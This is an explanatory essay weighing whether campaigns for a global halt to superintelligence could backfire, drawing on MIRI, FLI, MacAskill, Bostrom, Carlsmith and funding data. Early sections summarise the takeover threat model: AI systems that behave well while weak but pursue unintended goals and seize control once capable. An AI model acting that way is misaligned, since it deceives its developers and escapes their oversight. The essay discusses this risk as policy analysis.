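# Could public campaigns for a global halt to superintelligence backfire?

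## The campaign for a global halt and the argument that it could backfire

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Some researchers expect that such a system would pursue goals its makers never intended and take control from humanity, which they call AI takeover. Some of them now campaign publicly for a global halt, an enforced worldwide stop to developing superintelligence that would last either indefinitely or until stated conditions are met.

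Other people who take the danger seriously doubt that the campaign helps, and worry that it could backfire by adding to the harm it aims to prevent. Talk of a halt might draw effort away from more useful work, persuade people that nothing can be done, or push governments to concentrate control over AI in a few hands. The philosopher William MacAskill named these effects in an argument about a book.

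### What the campaigners ask for

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out on 16 September 2025. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They want every country to outlaw the present race between AI companies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) summarises their proposal as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty of unlimited duration. Governments would monitor compute (the specialised chips and computing time that AI systems need) and, as a last resort, disable rogue data centres. Bostrom reads Yudkowsky and Soares as still favouring superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay, with a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide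 the planet through the transition.

Their reasons concern how developers make these systems, and Rob Bensinger, a colleague of theirs at MIRI, has summarized the argument. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. They adjust the system repeatedly until it performs well in training, which produces a mess of partly conflicting drives that happen to balance at good performance. When developers find a misbehaviour, they patch it, usually without knowing its cause. A more capable system then finds options that nobody foresaw or trained it for, and its drives can lead it to act in ways its developers would hate.

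MIRI thinks testing does not solve this because the tests come too early. Bensinger compares the developers to a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The general may behave well while he is too weak to seize power, but the ruler learns little from this about what he will do once he is strong enough. The same problem arises even if AI improves slowly and smoothly. MIRI's staff therefore consider current safety research relevant but insufficient, and they call for the race to stop, while others would accept slowing it down. They do not object to self-driving cars or narrow AI for medical research.

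Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a disagreement over tone among people who worry about AI. The incrementalists think that moderate language preserves good relations with academia, industry and government. MIRI's people think that the public has had enough of hedged, focus-grouped talk and might rise up against AI if someone made the case plainly. Alexander observes that each side sincerely holds its position and also believes its own message is better public relations.

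A much shorter demand followed in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and that people will keep control of the result, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI, along with Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser.

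It is unclear how many people have signed the Statement. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, gave an early count of over 50,000. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 beside the Statement. On 26 July, the Statement's own site showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The last two totals cannot both be right if they count signatories the same way, and the lower, later one is safer to use.

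The Statement is less specific than the book. It leaves open who would enforce the prohibition, what would happen to existing chips, and who would decide whether scientists agree or the public has bought in. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. A sceptic could answer that conditions this loose might never be met, which would make the prohibition permanent. Either way, an objection to the book's treaty does not necessarily apply to the Statement.

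Milder demands have since appeared. Team Human's petition *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which popular video creators are promoting in October 2026, asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements". FLI has continued to press for stronger action. When world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the AI race in September 2026, Anthony Aguirre (2026) responded for FLI in *Statement*, welcoming talk of pacing but saying that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

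### The exchange between MacAskill and Bensinger

MacAskill reviewed the book in a short Twitter post. He called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important" but criticised the case for near-certain doom. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares had skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. During that period, people could use huge amounts of AI labour to work on alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, with each generation of systems helping to align the next.

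He argued that the halt itself was extremely unlikely to happen, could do harm if governments carried it out badly, and distracted from concrete technical and governance measures that were already available. He added that if people wanted to ban something, they could ban certain sorts of AI, such as systems trained on long tasks or systems that act with a high degree of independence.

In his reply, Bensinger took MacAskill to be more or less telling governments to let the race continue. He argued that this position depended on several premises all being true: that researchers could solve alignment with the help of weaker AI, that they would have enough time, that the careful companies would make no important mistake, that the careless ones would turn out to be careful too, and that whoever ended up with superintelligence would use it wisely. Bensinger thought it hard to be more than 90 per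 cent confident in all of them, which left at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. He argued that anyone would take their family off a plane that carried that much risk.

Responding to objections to the halt, he agreed that the details of implementing it needed care. But he argued that counting a proposal's low odds against it could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, since many ideas look politically hopeless and then suddenly become viable. He guessed that pressing for regulation and compute monitoring did little damage to other safety work, unless that work itself involved building superintelligent machines. Someone who would favour government action only under certain conditions could say so loudly and let others judge whether the conditions hold.

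MacAskill answered that Bensinger had misunderstood him. He described a view in which the risk of AI takeover is high but not extremely high (for example, 1 to 40 per cent; he has put his own figure at 1 to 10). On that view, the right response is a broad approach he called "everything and the kitchen sink", which pursues many technical and policy measures at once, including ways of slowing AI down at critical moments, with each measure reducing the risk somewhat.

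He listed ways in which promoting the book's view could be "meaningfully bad". Fewer people might pursue the easier wins, so effort would go where it reduces risk less. People might also make the wrong trade-offs, for example by centralising AI development so intensely that human takeover (a person or small group using AI to seize illegitimate, lasting power) becomes more likely. Or they might become defeatist, reasoning that a decades-long international ban will never happen and that working on the risk is therefore pointless. He wrote that climate change already gets this reaction because of the doom-laden messages around it.

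He hedged these points. He was "pretty agnostic" about whether Yudkowsky and Soares had done net good or harm by shouting their message. He said explicitly that the danger of defeatism was no reason to mislead anyone about one's views. He thought it would be extremely valuable to have the option of slowing AI development in future, and he supported government monitoring of compute. He admitted that a failed conversation with a potential donor had influenced his feelings about the subject.

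He also differs from the campaigners more than their shared talk of slowing down suggests. He goes back and forth on whether faster AI development is good or bad at present, and leans towards thinking it mildly good. An earlier start, he argues, would lengthen the later period in which AI speeds up its own improvement, and would alert society sooner. So he worries about the campaign's side effects, but is also unsure whether he wants it to succeed now.

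Bensinger linked to the correction at the top of his post. In a published conversation with Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, he said that he had been overconfident in his main guess about MacAskill's position, and that he should have presented MacAskill with a set of dilemmas instead of constructing a view for him. But he still thought that most readers of the review would have drawn the same conclusion about MacAskill's position, that some of the review's arguments were bad, and that MacAskill had played down his own worries. MacAskill acknowledged that he had worded the sentence about regulation poorly and said he had some sympathy with the complaint that the review lacked alarm.

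The exchange was courteous, but the disagreement about the book's central claim remained. Bensinger pointed out that MacAskill seemed to accept most of what MIRI cared about: that a slowdown would be good in principle, and that governments should get involved and monitor compute. Bensinger cared much less whether the risk was 20 to 50 per cent or far higher. Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to centre the book on the strongest claim, that superintelligence on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. Since they had also put that claim on the cover, he said, critics were entitled to answer it.

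The harm from the side effects also depends on which side of this disagreement is right. A campaign that draws people away from other measures wastes very little if nothing short of a halt would meaningfully reduce the risk, but the loss could be serious if a dozen modest measures would each help. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all other work would fall short, and said he still did not see the case.

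### A halt that fails, a halt that harms, a demand that harms

MacAskill's original sentence combined claims that need different evidence. One is that a global halt will not happen, and another is that a global halt would do harm. The claim that matters for backfire is that asking for a global halt does harm, whatever governments later decide.

The forecast that the demand will fail is the hardest argument to use, because a failed demand can still move opinion in a useful direction. The forecast may also be self-fulfilling, as Bensinger said. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, shows how in a 2026 essay. He imagines two rival countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent; if the rival does, it is 60 per cent; if both go slowly, it is 10 per cent. If you expect the rival to race, you do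 better to race. If you expect it to hold back, you may well do better to hold back too, because racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each player wants to match the other, so the outcome is stable whether both race or both wait, and expectations help settle which happens. By contrast, each player in a prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting no matter what the other does. Carlsmith does not claim that the real incentives between the United States and China match his numbers, and he warns that a single government that does not believe in the danger would race regardless. But if the situation resembles a stag hunt, confidently announcing that nobody will ever cooperate can make a race more likely.

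MacAskill's point about laggards is about the policy of a halt rather than the campaign for one. If the leading developers stop and the ones behind them do not, the gap closes. If development then resumes before anyone has solved alignment, more competitors will be racing at the front, with less room for any of them to pause over safety. This is a real danger, but it requires a halt that binds the leaders and misses the rest, and the campaigners ask for one that binds everybody. To use this point against the campaign, a critic would still have to show that demanding a complete halt makes a partial one more likely. That may be true, since governments often deliver only part of what activists want.

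The claim about speech does not depend on a halt being enacted, because someone can hear the demand, decide that the cause is hopeless and go to work on something else. Centralisation is an intermediate case, because the demand does damage only if officials respond to it, though their response need not be a halt.

Critics who are nearly certain that no halt will happen cannot also give much weight to the damage a halt would do, because that damage is just as unlikely. But the same certainty strengthens their complaint about speech. If the campaign has no chance of achieving a halt, only its other influence can outweigh its side effects.

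### Older and wider versions of the worry

The campaign and the argument against it predate the 2025 book. In 2023 FLI published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, including that of Elon Musk, who later founded his own AI laboratory. That July BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, circulated a letter with a more hopeful view of AI. According to Fortune (2023), BCS said in an accompanying statement that a pause was unrealistic and would play into the hands of bad actors. In March 2026, TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reported that FLI's critics in Silicon Valley and the White House still say its efforts will slow innovation and cede ground to China. Much of this repeats the policy claim and the forecast, but it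 comes from people who mostly do not share the fear of AI takeover.

Bostrom's 2026 paper makes a more careful version of the argument from an unusual starting point. It considers only the interests of people alive today, who will otherwise die of ageing or disease. Suppose a person would live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, the best course in his models is often to reach the threshold of superintelligence quickly and pause there for months or a few years. A reader who also counts future generations has no reason to accept the 97 per cent figure, and Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work.

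His list of fourteen things that could go wrong does not depend on the calculation. Nine of them require an actual pause. For example, a pause could come too early and turn people against later ones, push work into military programmes, or harden into a permanent ban. The other five require only a call for a pause. Such a call could lead to clumsy regulation that adds costs without reducing the danger. If it is ignored and no catastrophe follows, those who gave the warning could lose their credibility. It could also alert rival states to the technology's importance, radicalise some supporters and polarise everyone else, or provoke AI companies into uniting against safety researchers.

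Bostrom attaches no probabilities to any of these and describes his sketches of possible pauses as "the merest schematics", so the list is best read as a set of hypotheses. He finds the ways to backfire "many and quite plausible", but he also says a failed call for a pause might help by bringing more money to safety work, as the more acceptable alternative, or by prompting the world to prepare more seriously. He thinks a moratorium that officials adopt for pragmatic reasons is less likely to become too long or permanent than one that grows out of a mass movement stigmatising the idea of superintelligence.

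Carlsmith argues for restraint because safety research takes time. He says that anyone who admits that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down, yet opposes slowing down, is in effect planning to die in those scenarios. He wants governments and companies to start "building the brakes" so that they can restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows the need. Of the individual measures, he is relatively hopeful about domestic regulation, and he thinks the hard questions are international.

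His worries about restraint overlap heavily with MacAskill's and Bostrom's. His central concern is that international restraint tends to concentrate power and centralise AI development. He also stresses that democracies might unwisely give up ground to authoritarian regimes. He mentions, too, that badly judged efforts could cause backlash or polarisation without improving safety, and that progress could accumulate during a halt and then arrive all at once in a society that has not adapted to it. He asks advocates to admit these trade-offs and to accept that they could make the kinds of restraint actually available a bad idea overall, even while a substantial risk of AI takeover remains. He supports significant effort towards restraint, but disagrees with those who want the AI safety community to more or less give up on technical work and campaign almost exclusively for restraint.

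## Misallocated effort: drawing people and money away from other safety work

MacAskill worried that fewer people would pursue the easier wins if the book's view spread. That would happen only if the message that nothing short of a halt is enough reached people who would otherwise work on alignment, test AI systems for dangerous abilities, protect those systems from theft or draft modest regulation. They would also have to believe it and act on it, by changing jobs, redirecting a grant or dropping a bill. Dropping this work would do harm only if it was useful and nobody else took it over.

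FLI's Statement does not claim that other safety work is useless, but MIRI comes much closer to saying so. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, gave the organisation's objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and wrote that "nothing less than this" would stop misaligned AI from destroying humanity. But where governments lack the will for a moratorium, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. MacAskill also wants governments to have that option, so campaigners are doing some work that their critics support.

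It is also unclear how many people the message persuades. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation, and that public concern rises when the message is about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If most of the public is unmoved, the campaign will divert few of them, and hardly any were doing safety work anyway. But the people most open to the message already worry about AI takeover, and they are also the ones with safety jobs to leave and safety grants to redirect, so a campaign could draw effort away from other safety work even if it fails to persuade the public.

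Finally, a campaign draws effort away from other safety work only if that effort would otherwise have gone there. An alignment researcher who resigns to write opinion pieces takes effort away from research, but a retired teacher who reads the book and starts phoning her senator does not. Similarly, a donation takes money from safety tests if the donor would otherwise have funded them, but not if the donor would have spent it on a holiday.

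### What a campaign has to gain to cover its costs

A simple formula shows where the disagreement lies:

Net benefit = Δ*h* × (*r* − *r*ₕ) − *d*

Here Δ*h* is how much the campaign raises the probability of an effective global halt. The risk of AI takeover is *r* without a halt and *r*ₕ with one. The last term, *d*, is the risk reduction lost because people campaigned instead of doing other work.

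Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If a campaign raises the chance of an effective halt by one percentage point, it lowers the risk of takeover by 0.08 points when *r* is 10 per cent and *r*ₕ is 2 per cent, and by 0.75 points when they are 95 and 20 per cent. These figures leave out the work that the campaign displaces. If that work would have lowered the risk by 0.3 points, the campaign raises the risk by a net 0.22 points with the lower values and reduces it by a net 0.45 points with the higher ones.

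The table also includes the two ends of MacAskill's example range, 1 and 40 per cent, and assumes that a halt would remove four-fifths of the risk in both cases. The last column shows how much a campaign must raise the chance of a halt to make up for displaced work worth 0.1 points.

| Risk without a halt | Risk with a halt | Gain from one extra point of halt probability | Extra halt probability needed to offset a loss of 0.1 points |
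|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.008 points | 12.5 points |
| 10% | 2% | 0.08 points | 1.25 points |
| 40% | 8% | 0.32 points | 0.31 points |
| 95% | 20% | 0.75 points | 0.13 points |

Someone who puts the risk at 40 per cent will reach a conclusion much closer to MIRI's than to that of someone who puts it at 1 per cent. MacAskill's range includes people who should welcome even a campaign that is unlikely to succeed, and people who should reject almost any campaign. A critic who puts the risk at 40 per cent can firmly object to a campaign only if the work it displaces is valuable.

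Estimates of *d* tend to fall as estimates of *r* rise, though, and for a good reason. If humanity avoids takeover only when five independent things go right, each with an even chance, the chance of success is about 3 per cent, and work that raises one of the five from 50 to 60 per cent adds only 0.6 percentage points. If just one thing has to go right, the same work adds 10 points. Bensinger's list of premises that must all be true has the same structure. A person who sees many independent obstacles will think both that the danger is extreme and that most displaced work was achieving little. This widens the gap between the two sides, because such a person sees more benefit in the campaign and less loss from the work it displaces.

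The value of *d* can also be negative. Suppose that a campaign recruits a hundred people, of whom ten leave safety jobs and ninety had never done anything about AI. The work of the ten is lost, but some of the ninety may retrain as researchers or press their representatives for mandatory safety tests. If they add more than the ten would have done, other safety work gains overall. Only the recruits' effect on other safety work belongs in *d*, because Δ*h* already includes their effect on the chance of a halt.

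The formula covers only AI takeover, so it would overstate the benefit of a halt that made human takeover more likely. It leaves out the partial slowdowns that a campaign might bring about. It also treats the halt and the research as separate, although the risk that remains with a halt depends partly on what researchers do during it.

### Whether the easier wins are wins

MacAskill's broad approach depends on the benefits of many measures adding up. Some supporters of a halt reply that such measures are not wins if the risk stays high after everyone has taken them. One supporter told MacAskill that he did not expect the measures to bring the risk below 50 per cent.

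This reply fails as arithmetic, because reducing the risk from 90 to 80 per cent saves as much in expectation as reducing it from 20 to 10. A measure is worthless only if it changes nothing, and the reply does not establish that. The reply makes more sense as advice about what to aim for. If a set of measures can never make the world safe, a movement that treats them as its whole plan will stop too early. But MacAskill's plan included mechanisms for slowing AI at critical moments, so this advice is not obviously an objection to it.

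Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger reason to put *d* near zero, at least for alignment research. MIRI reported in its 2024 strategy update that both men think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They want people to pursue cognitive enhancement first, for example through uploading (running a human mind on a computer), and leave alignment to the smarter humans it produces. If they are right, the world loses very little when a researcher gives up alignment work to campaign. The argument does not cover work on security, testing, or the regulation that would detect a dangerous project, all of which a halt would need.

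The update said that MIRI's staff had different levels of hope about the proposal, and one of them recorded a dissent from the whole change of strategy. The dissenter agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pressing for regulation, but thought that over a longer period it had more to offer than others in research. They wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers, because they thought government advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies lacked strong technical evidence and safety standards based on sound measurements. They also expected more from an academic consensus on the risks than from substantial regulation in the following one to three years. On this view, the world might lose some of that evidence and work on standards when a research group turns to campaigning.

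Carlsmith treats progress in making AI safe, better evaluation of the risks, and restraint in building more capable systems as all necessary. The extra time that restraint provides is useful only if somebody makes progress on safety during it. He expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research because human researchers are too scarce and too slow, but the amount of time available would still matter. He therefore thinks it is well worth making a serious attempt to learn how to make AI safe, above all automated alignment researchers, even for people who expect alignment to be hard.

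He also thinks the strictest proposals, which would shut down basically all AI development, may shut down the alignment research that the halt was supposed to make time for. Writing rules that stop development but permit alignment research is among the harder parts of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept losing that research for now, since they want enhanced humans to do it later. But campaigners who hope to resume development once researchers have made AI safe need the research to continue during the halt, and they have the most to lose if alignment researchers leave the field in the meantime.

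Carlsmith's case against abandoning technical work is sound unless we are nearly certain that the work will fail. But it doesn't settle where a donor should give more money, because someone who believes in both technical work and campaigning still needs to know how much of each is already being done.

### MIRI's move from research to campaigning

MIRI is the clearest case of an organisation that gave up other safety work to campaign for a halt. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It worked mainly on technical problems from 2013, and in 2017 it began a new programme that relied more on engineering.

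In December 2020, Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to communications and governance in 2023. So the research shrank at least two years before the campaign began, because the people running it had lost confidence in it, and the campaign used capacity that was already free.

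However, the campaign's early success may have drawn some effort away from research. MIRI gave two reasons for the change in 2023: it had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful about communication. The public had responded better than expected to an interview with Yudkowsky that February and to his article in *Time* in March. Without that response, MIRI might have looked for another research programme.

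The amounts are modest. MIRI (2025) reports that it spent between $5.4 million (in 2022) and $7.7 million (in 2020) a year from 2019 to 2024, and expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. Its median projection for 2026 is $8 million, including about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which is now largely governance work. The communications team had about seven full-time members at the end of 2025, counting Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI still supports a small amount of alignment research. Even if all of its present budget would otherwise have paid for alignment research, the loss would be $8 million a year.

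The loss would be larger if MIRI's example led others away from technical research. One reader of the 2024 update predicted that MIRI would probably fail to gain much political influence but would succeed in dissuading people from technical research. If this were happening on a large scale, the technical field's growth should have slowed.

### Money and staff across the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Non-technical work, which includes policy and governance of every kind, grew from about 100 to about 500. Technical staffing doubled even though FLI's pause letter, Yudkowsky's *Time* article and MIRI's change of strategy all came during those three years.

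This is evidence against large numbers of people leaving research, but a smaller number may have left. Technical staffing might have reached 700 without the campaign. The technical share of the field fell from three-quarters to just over half, which could be due to displacement or to growing interest in AI policy among governments and donors. The figures are one person's estimates, and they end too early to show much of the effect of a book published in September 2025.

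Halt advocacy accounts for a small part of the non-technical total. PauseAI US, a grassroots group that organises protests and lobbying for a pause, had three staff in late 2025 and a yearly budget of about $440,000. Together, PauseAI US and MIRI's communications team have about ten people. FLI and several other groups also campaign, so the total is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to rival the technical field.

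Funding is similarly imbalanced. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes one technical research group's plan to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. It also reports that Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20–40 million. These totals include some money for advocacy as well as technical work, but MIRI's whole projected budget for 2026 is 8 per cent of what Macroscopic alone plans to give.

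MIRI's recent fundraising gives some idea of whether the campaign's money is new. In 2024 MIRI said it did not know how many funders of its alignment research would pay for communications and policy. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 people gave $1.8 million in the December 2025 fundraiser, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of it. About 195 of the donors were new to MIRI and gave 38 per cent of the funds, or roughly $0.7 million. Early in 2026 MIRI received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

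These sums total about $16.3 million, of which new small donors gave around 4 per cent. Even they may have given to other safety groups before. Moskovitz gave more than 60 per cent, and his fortune also provides much of the money that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, spends on AI safety and other causes. The matching grant came from a fund that supports many safety organisations. Most of MIRI's new money therefore came from donors who already funded safety work, and it is most plausible that their money would otherwise have gone to other safety groups.

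Moskovitz's gift to MIRI did not necessarily take money from other projects. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports Coefficient Giving's total giving in 2025 as around $1 billion, a hundred times the size of that gift. When a donor is that rich, a shortage of good projects or of staff to assess them may limit safety funding more than a shortage of money does. If so, a gift to MIRI leaves no less for other projects. Evidence of displacement would be a grant that a funder refused or reduced because it had decided to back the halt.

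Some advocates complain that research draws money away from advocacy. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied in Washington for ambitious AI legislation, has closed, according to one account because of its own hiring mistakes and because funders favoured research over advocacy. Advocates have an interest in saying this, but the available funding figures fit their complaint better than the claim that campaigning is taking too much from other safety work. On present figures, technical work is so much larger than the campaign that moving one more person or dollar across would barely reduce it, yet would noticeably enlarge the campaign. Moving a researcher may still not be worthwhile, because someone gifted at research may be mediocre at campaigning.

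These accounts leave out two effects on funding. A donor who dislikes the demand for a halt may decline to fund any AI safety work, and another may give to moderate groups because they seem reasonable by comparison.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

In an older version of the displacement argument, critics say that talk about extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as reproducing social biases, spreading misinformation and displacing workers. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all.

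The researchers used an online panel to recruit 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, balancing the samples for gender and ideology. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about existential threats from AI. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

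Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, readers rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The only notable sign of distraction came from the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In every group, people judged immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

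This is decent evidence that a few alarming headlines do not displace people's other worries. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites it to support a general rule that people should assume claims of distraction are false unless someone shows otherwise. Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

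The general rule is too strong for donors and researchers. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but working hours and grant budgets are limited, so a researcher who spends time on a campaign has less time for alignment. The participants were members of the public who had no safety work to give up, and they answered straight after reading. The experiment tested whether warnings of catastrophe made them lose interest in bias and job losses, not whether a demand for a halt would make them lose interest in alignment or testing. MacAskill's claim concerns a few thousand specialists and funders over several years. An experiment to test it would have to show them different strategic messages and then track where they worked and what they funded.

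*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human-like, interprets the experiments in much the same way. It accepts them as evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but leaves open what they imply for funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### The attention of officials

Officials have little time for AI legislation, and a hearing about a treaty may take the place of a hearing about safety tests. So far the campaigners seem to have worked on modest regulation as well as drawn attention away from it. MIRI's governance researchers answer government consultations, and in 2024 and 2025 they joined the working groups on the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, where they tried to make the rules more relevant to misaligned AI. They also study how governments could monitor chips and verify what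 people use them for. A government could use that knowledge for a brief slowdown or an ordinary inspection regime as well as for a halt. MIRI also says members of Congress have told it that the book had a valuable influence on their thinking, but this is its own account of private conversations, and it concedes that no action has followed yet.

The clumsy regulation that Bostrom fears could displace safety work, because safety staff at AI companies would be filling in compliance forms when they might have been studying their systems to reduce risk. This could happen even if nobody believed that only a halt matters, since politicians need only want to be seen to respond.

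The mechanism is plausible, but it also applies to the broad approach. A politician who wants to appear active can turn a request for mandatory testing into paperwork at least as easily as a request for a global halt, and probably more easily, since testing rules already consist largely of documents that companies must file. A critic who counts this danger against the campaign in particular would have to show that demanding a halt produces worse regulation than demanding tests.

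## Effects on support for milder measures: confusion, backlash and pressure

A demand for a global halt also reaches people who reject it, including donors, officials and executives whose support milder measures depend on. Their reaction could hurt those measures in three ways. They may conclude that everyone who talks about AI safety wants to stop AI. They may stop listening to warnings when no disaster follows. And if they run AI companies or make AI policy, they may join forces against anyone who warns of the danger. But the demand could also help, because mandatory safety tests look modest beside a proposal to halt development altogether. The effect depends largely on whether the audience sees supporters of a halt and supporters of milder measures as one movement or as separate ones.

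### Taking "AI safety" to mean "stop AI"

A failed conversation with a potential donor influenced MacAskill's feelings about the book. This person took the risk of AI takeover very seriously and, by MacAskill's account, could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. MacAskill was urging them to start giving, but they took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI development, believed that would never happen, and were annoyed to be hearing "such a dumb idea". MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* was a big factor in this reaction.

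If he was right, the loss was large, because someone able to double the field's donations could give many times MIRI's yearly budget. Even a small chance of deterring such donors should worry the campaigners.

The story is still weak evidence. MacAskill gives only his side of the conversation and does not say that the donor had read the article. The donor might have picked up the idea from news coverage of FLI's 2023 pause letter, or from opponents of regulation. The donor might also have declined anyway, since rich people turn down most requests for money. The story also leaves out anyone the campaign attracted. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to ask many potential donors what they think AI safety means, and check whether those who had heard of the halt campaign gave less than similar people who had not.

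A more public example came with FLI's Statement in October 2025. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House earlier that year, called it counterproductive and silly. Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter, although the proposed prohibition covers only superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, answered both men in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He pointed out that Krishnan does not expect even human-level AI any time soon. If Krishnan is right, the prohibition would stop very little for years.

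Anyone can compare Krishnan's label with the text, so this example is firmer evidence than the donor story. But the label may have been a political tactic rather than a misunderstanding. Krishnan opposed the Statement, and nothing in the exchange suggests he would have backed mandatory safety tests if FLI had kept quiet. If the label did damage, it probably did so among people who heard it from him and never read the Statement.

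More careful wording may not prevent this. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to requiring developers to show first that it is safe, because he could not see how existing research could continue under that condition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed that the drafters added the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

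Conversation may work better. At a 2026 conference that PauseAI US held in Washington, the campaigner Connor Leahy described meeting a congressional staffer who asked whether his group were "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy replied that a pause by one country alone would obviously be dumb and that he wanted a negotiated international deal, as in the Cold War. The staffer reportedly became curious. This is another second-hand anecdote, but it suggests that campaigners can sometimes correct the confusion in a meeting, though they can't do that for someone who has seen only a headline.

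### Unheeded warnings and an industry that closes ranks

Bostrom's list of dangers includes the loss of credibility after an unheeded warning. How much credibility a campaigner should lose depends on what they predicted. Suppose a campaigner gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster within three years and a sceptic gives 1 per cent. After three quiet years, a listener should roughly halve the odds that the campaigner is right rather than the sceptic, because the campaigner gave that outcome a probability of 0.50 and the sceptic gave it 0.99. If the campaigner had given only a 5 per cent chance of disaster in those three years and expected most of the danger later, the odds would fall by about 4 per cent.

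Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, so years in which nobody builds it are very little evidence against this. But audiences may remember only that somebody said AI would kill everyone, and then lose trust in researchers who never said it.

Mowshowitz thinks something like this happened after 2023. He declined to sign FLI's pause letter but was glad it existed, and he now calls that reaction a mistake. He writes that critics have used the letter for years to mock anyone who suggests that advanced AI might be dangerous, claiming that such people must have wanted the pause. He also thinks the letter weakened the Center for AI Safety's milder statement of May 2023, which said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

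His testimony carries some weight because he supports the later, milder Statement and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm. But he cannot show how much support the Statement would have received without the letter. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the Statement two months after the letter. One could as easily argue that the letter helped by making a single sentence about priorities look safe to sign.

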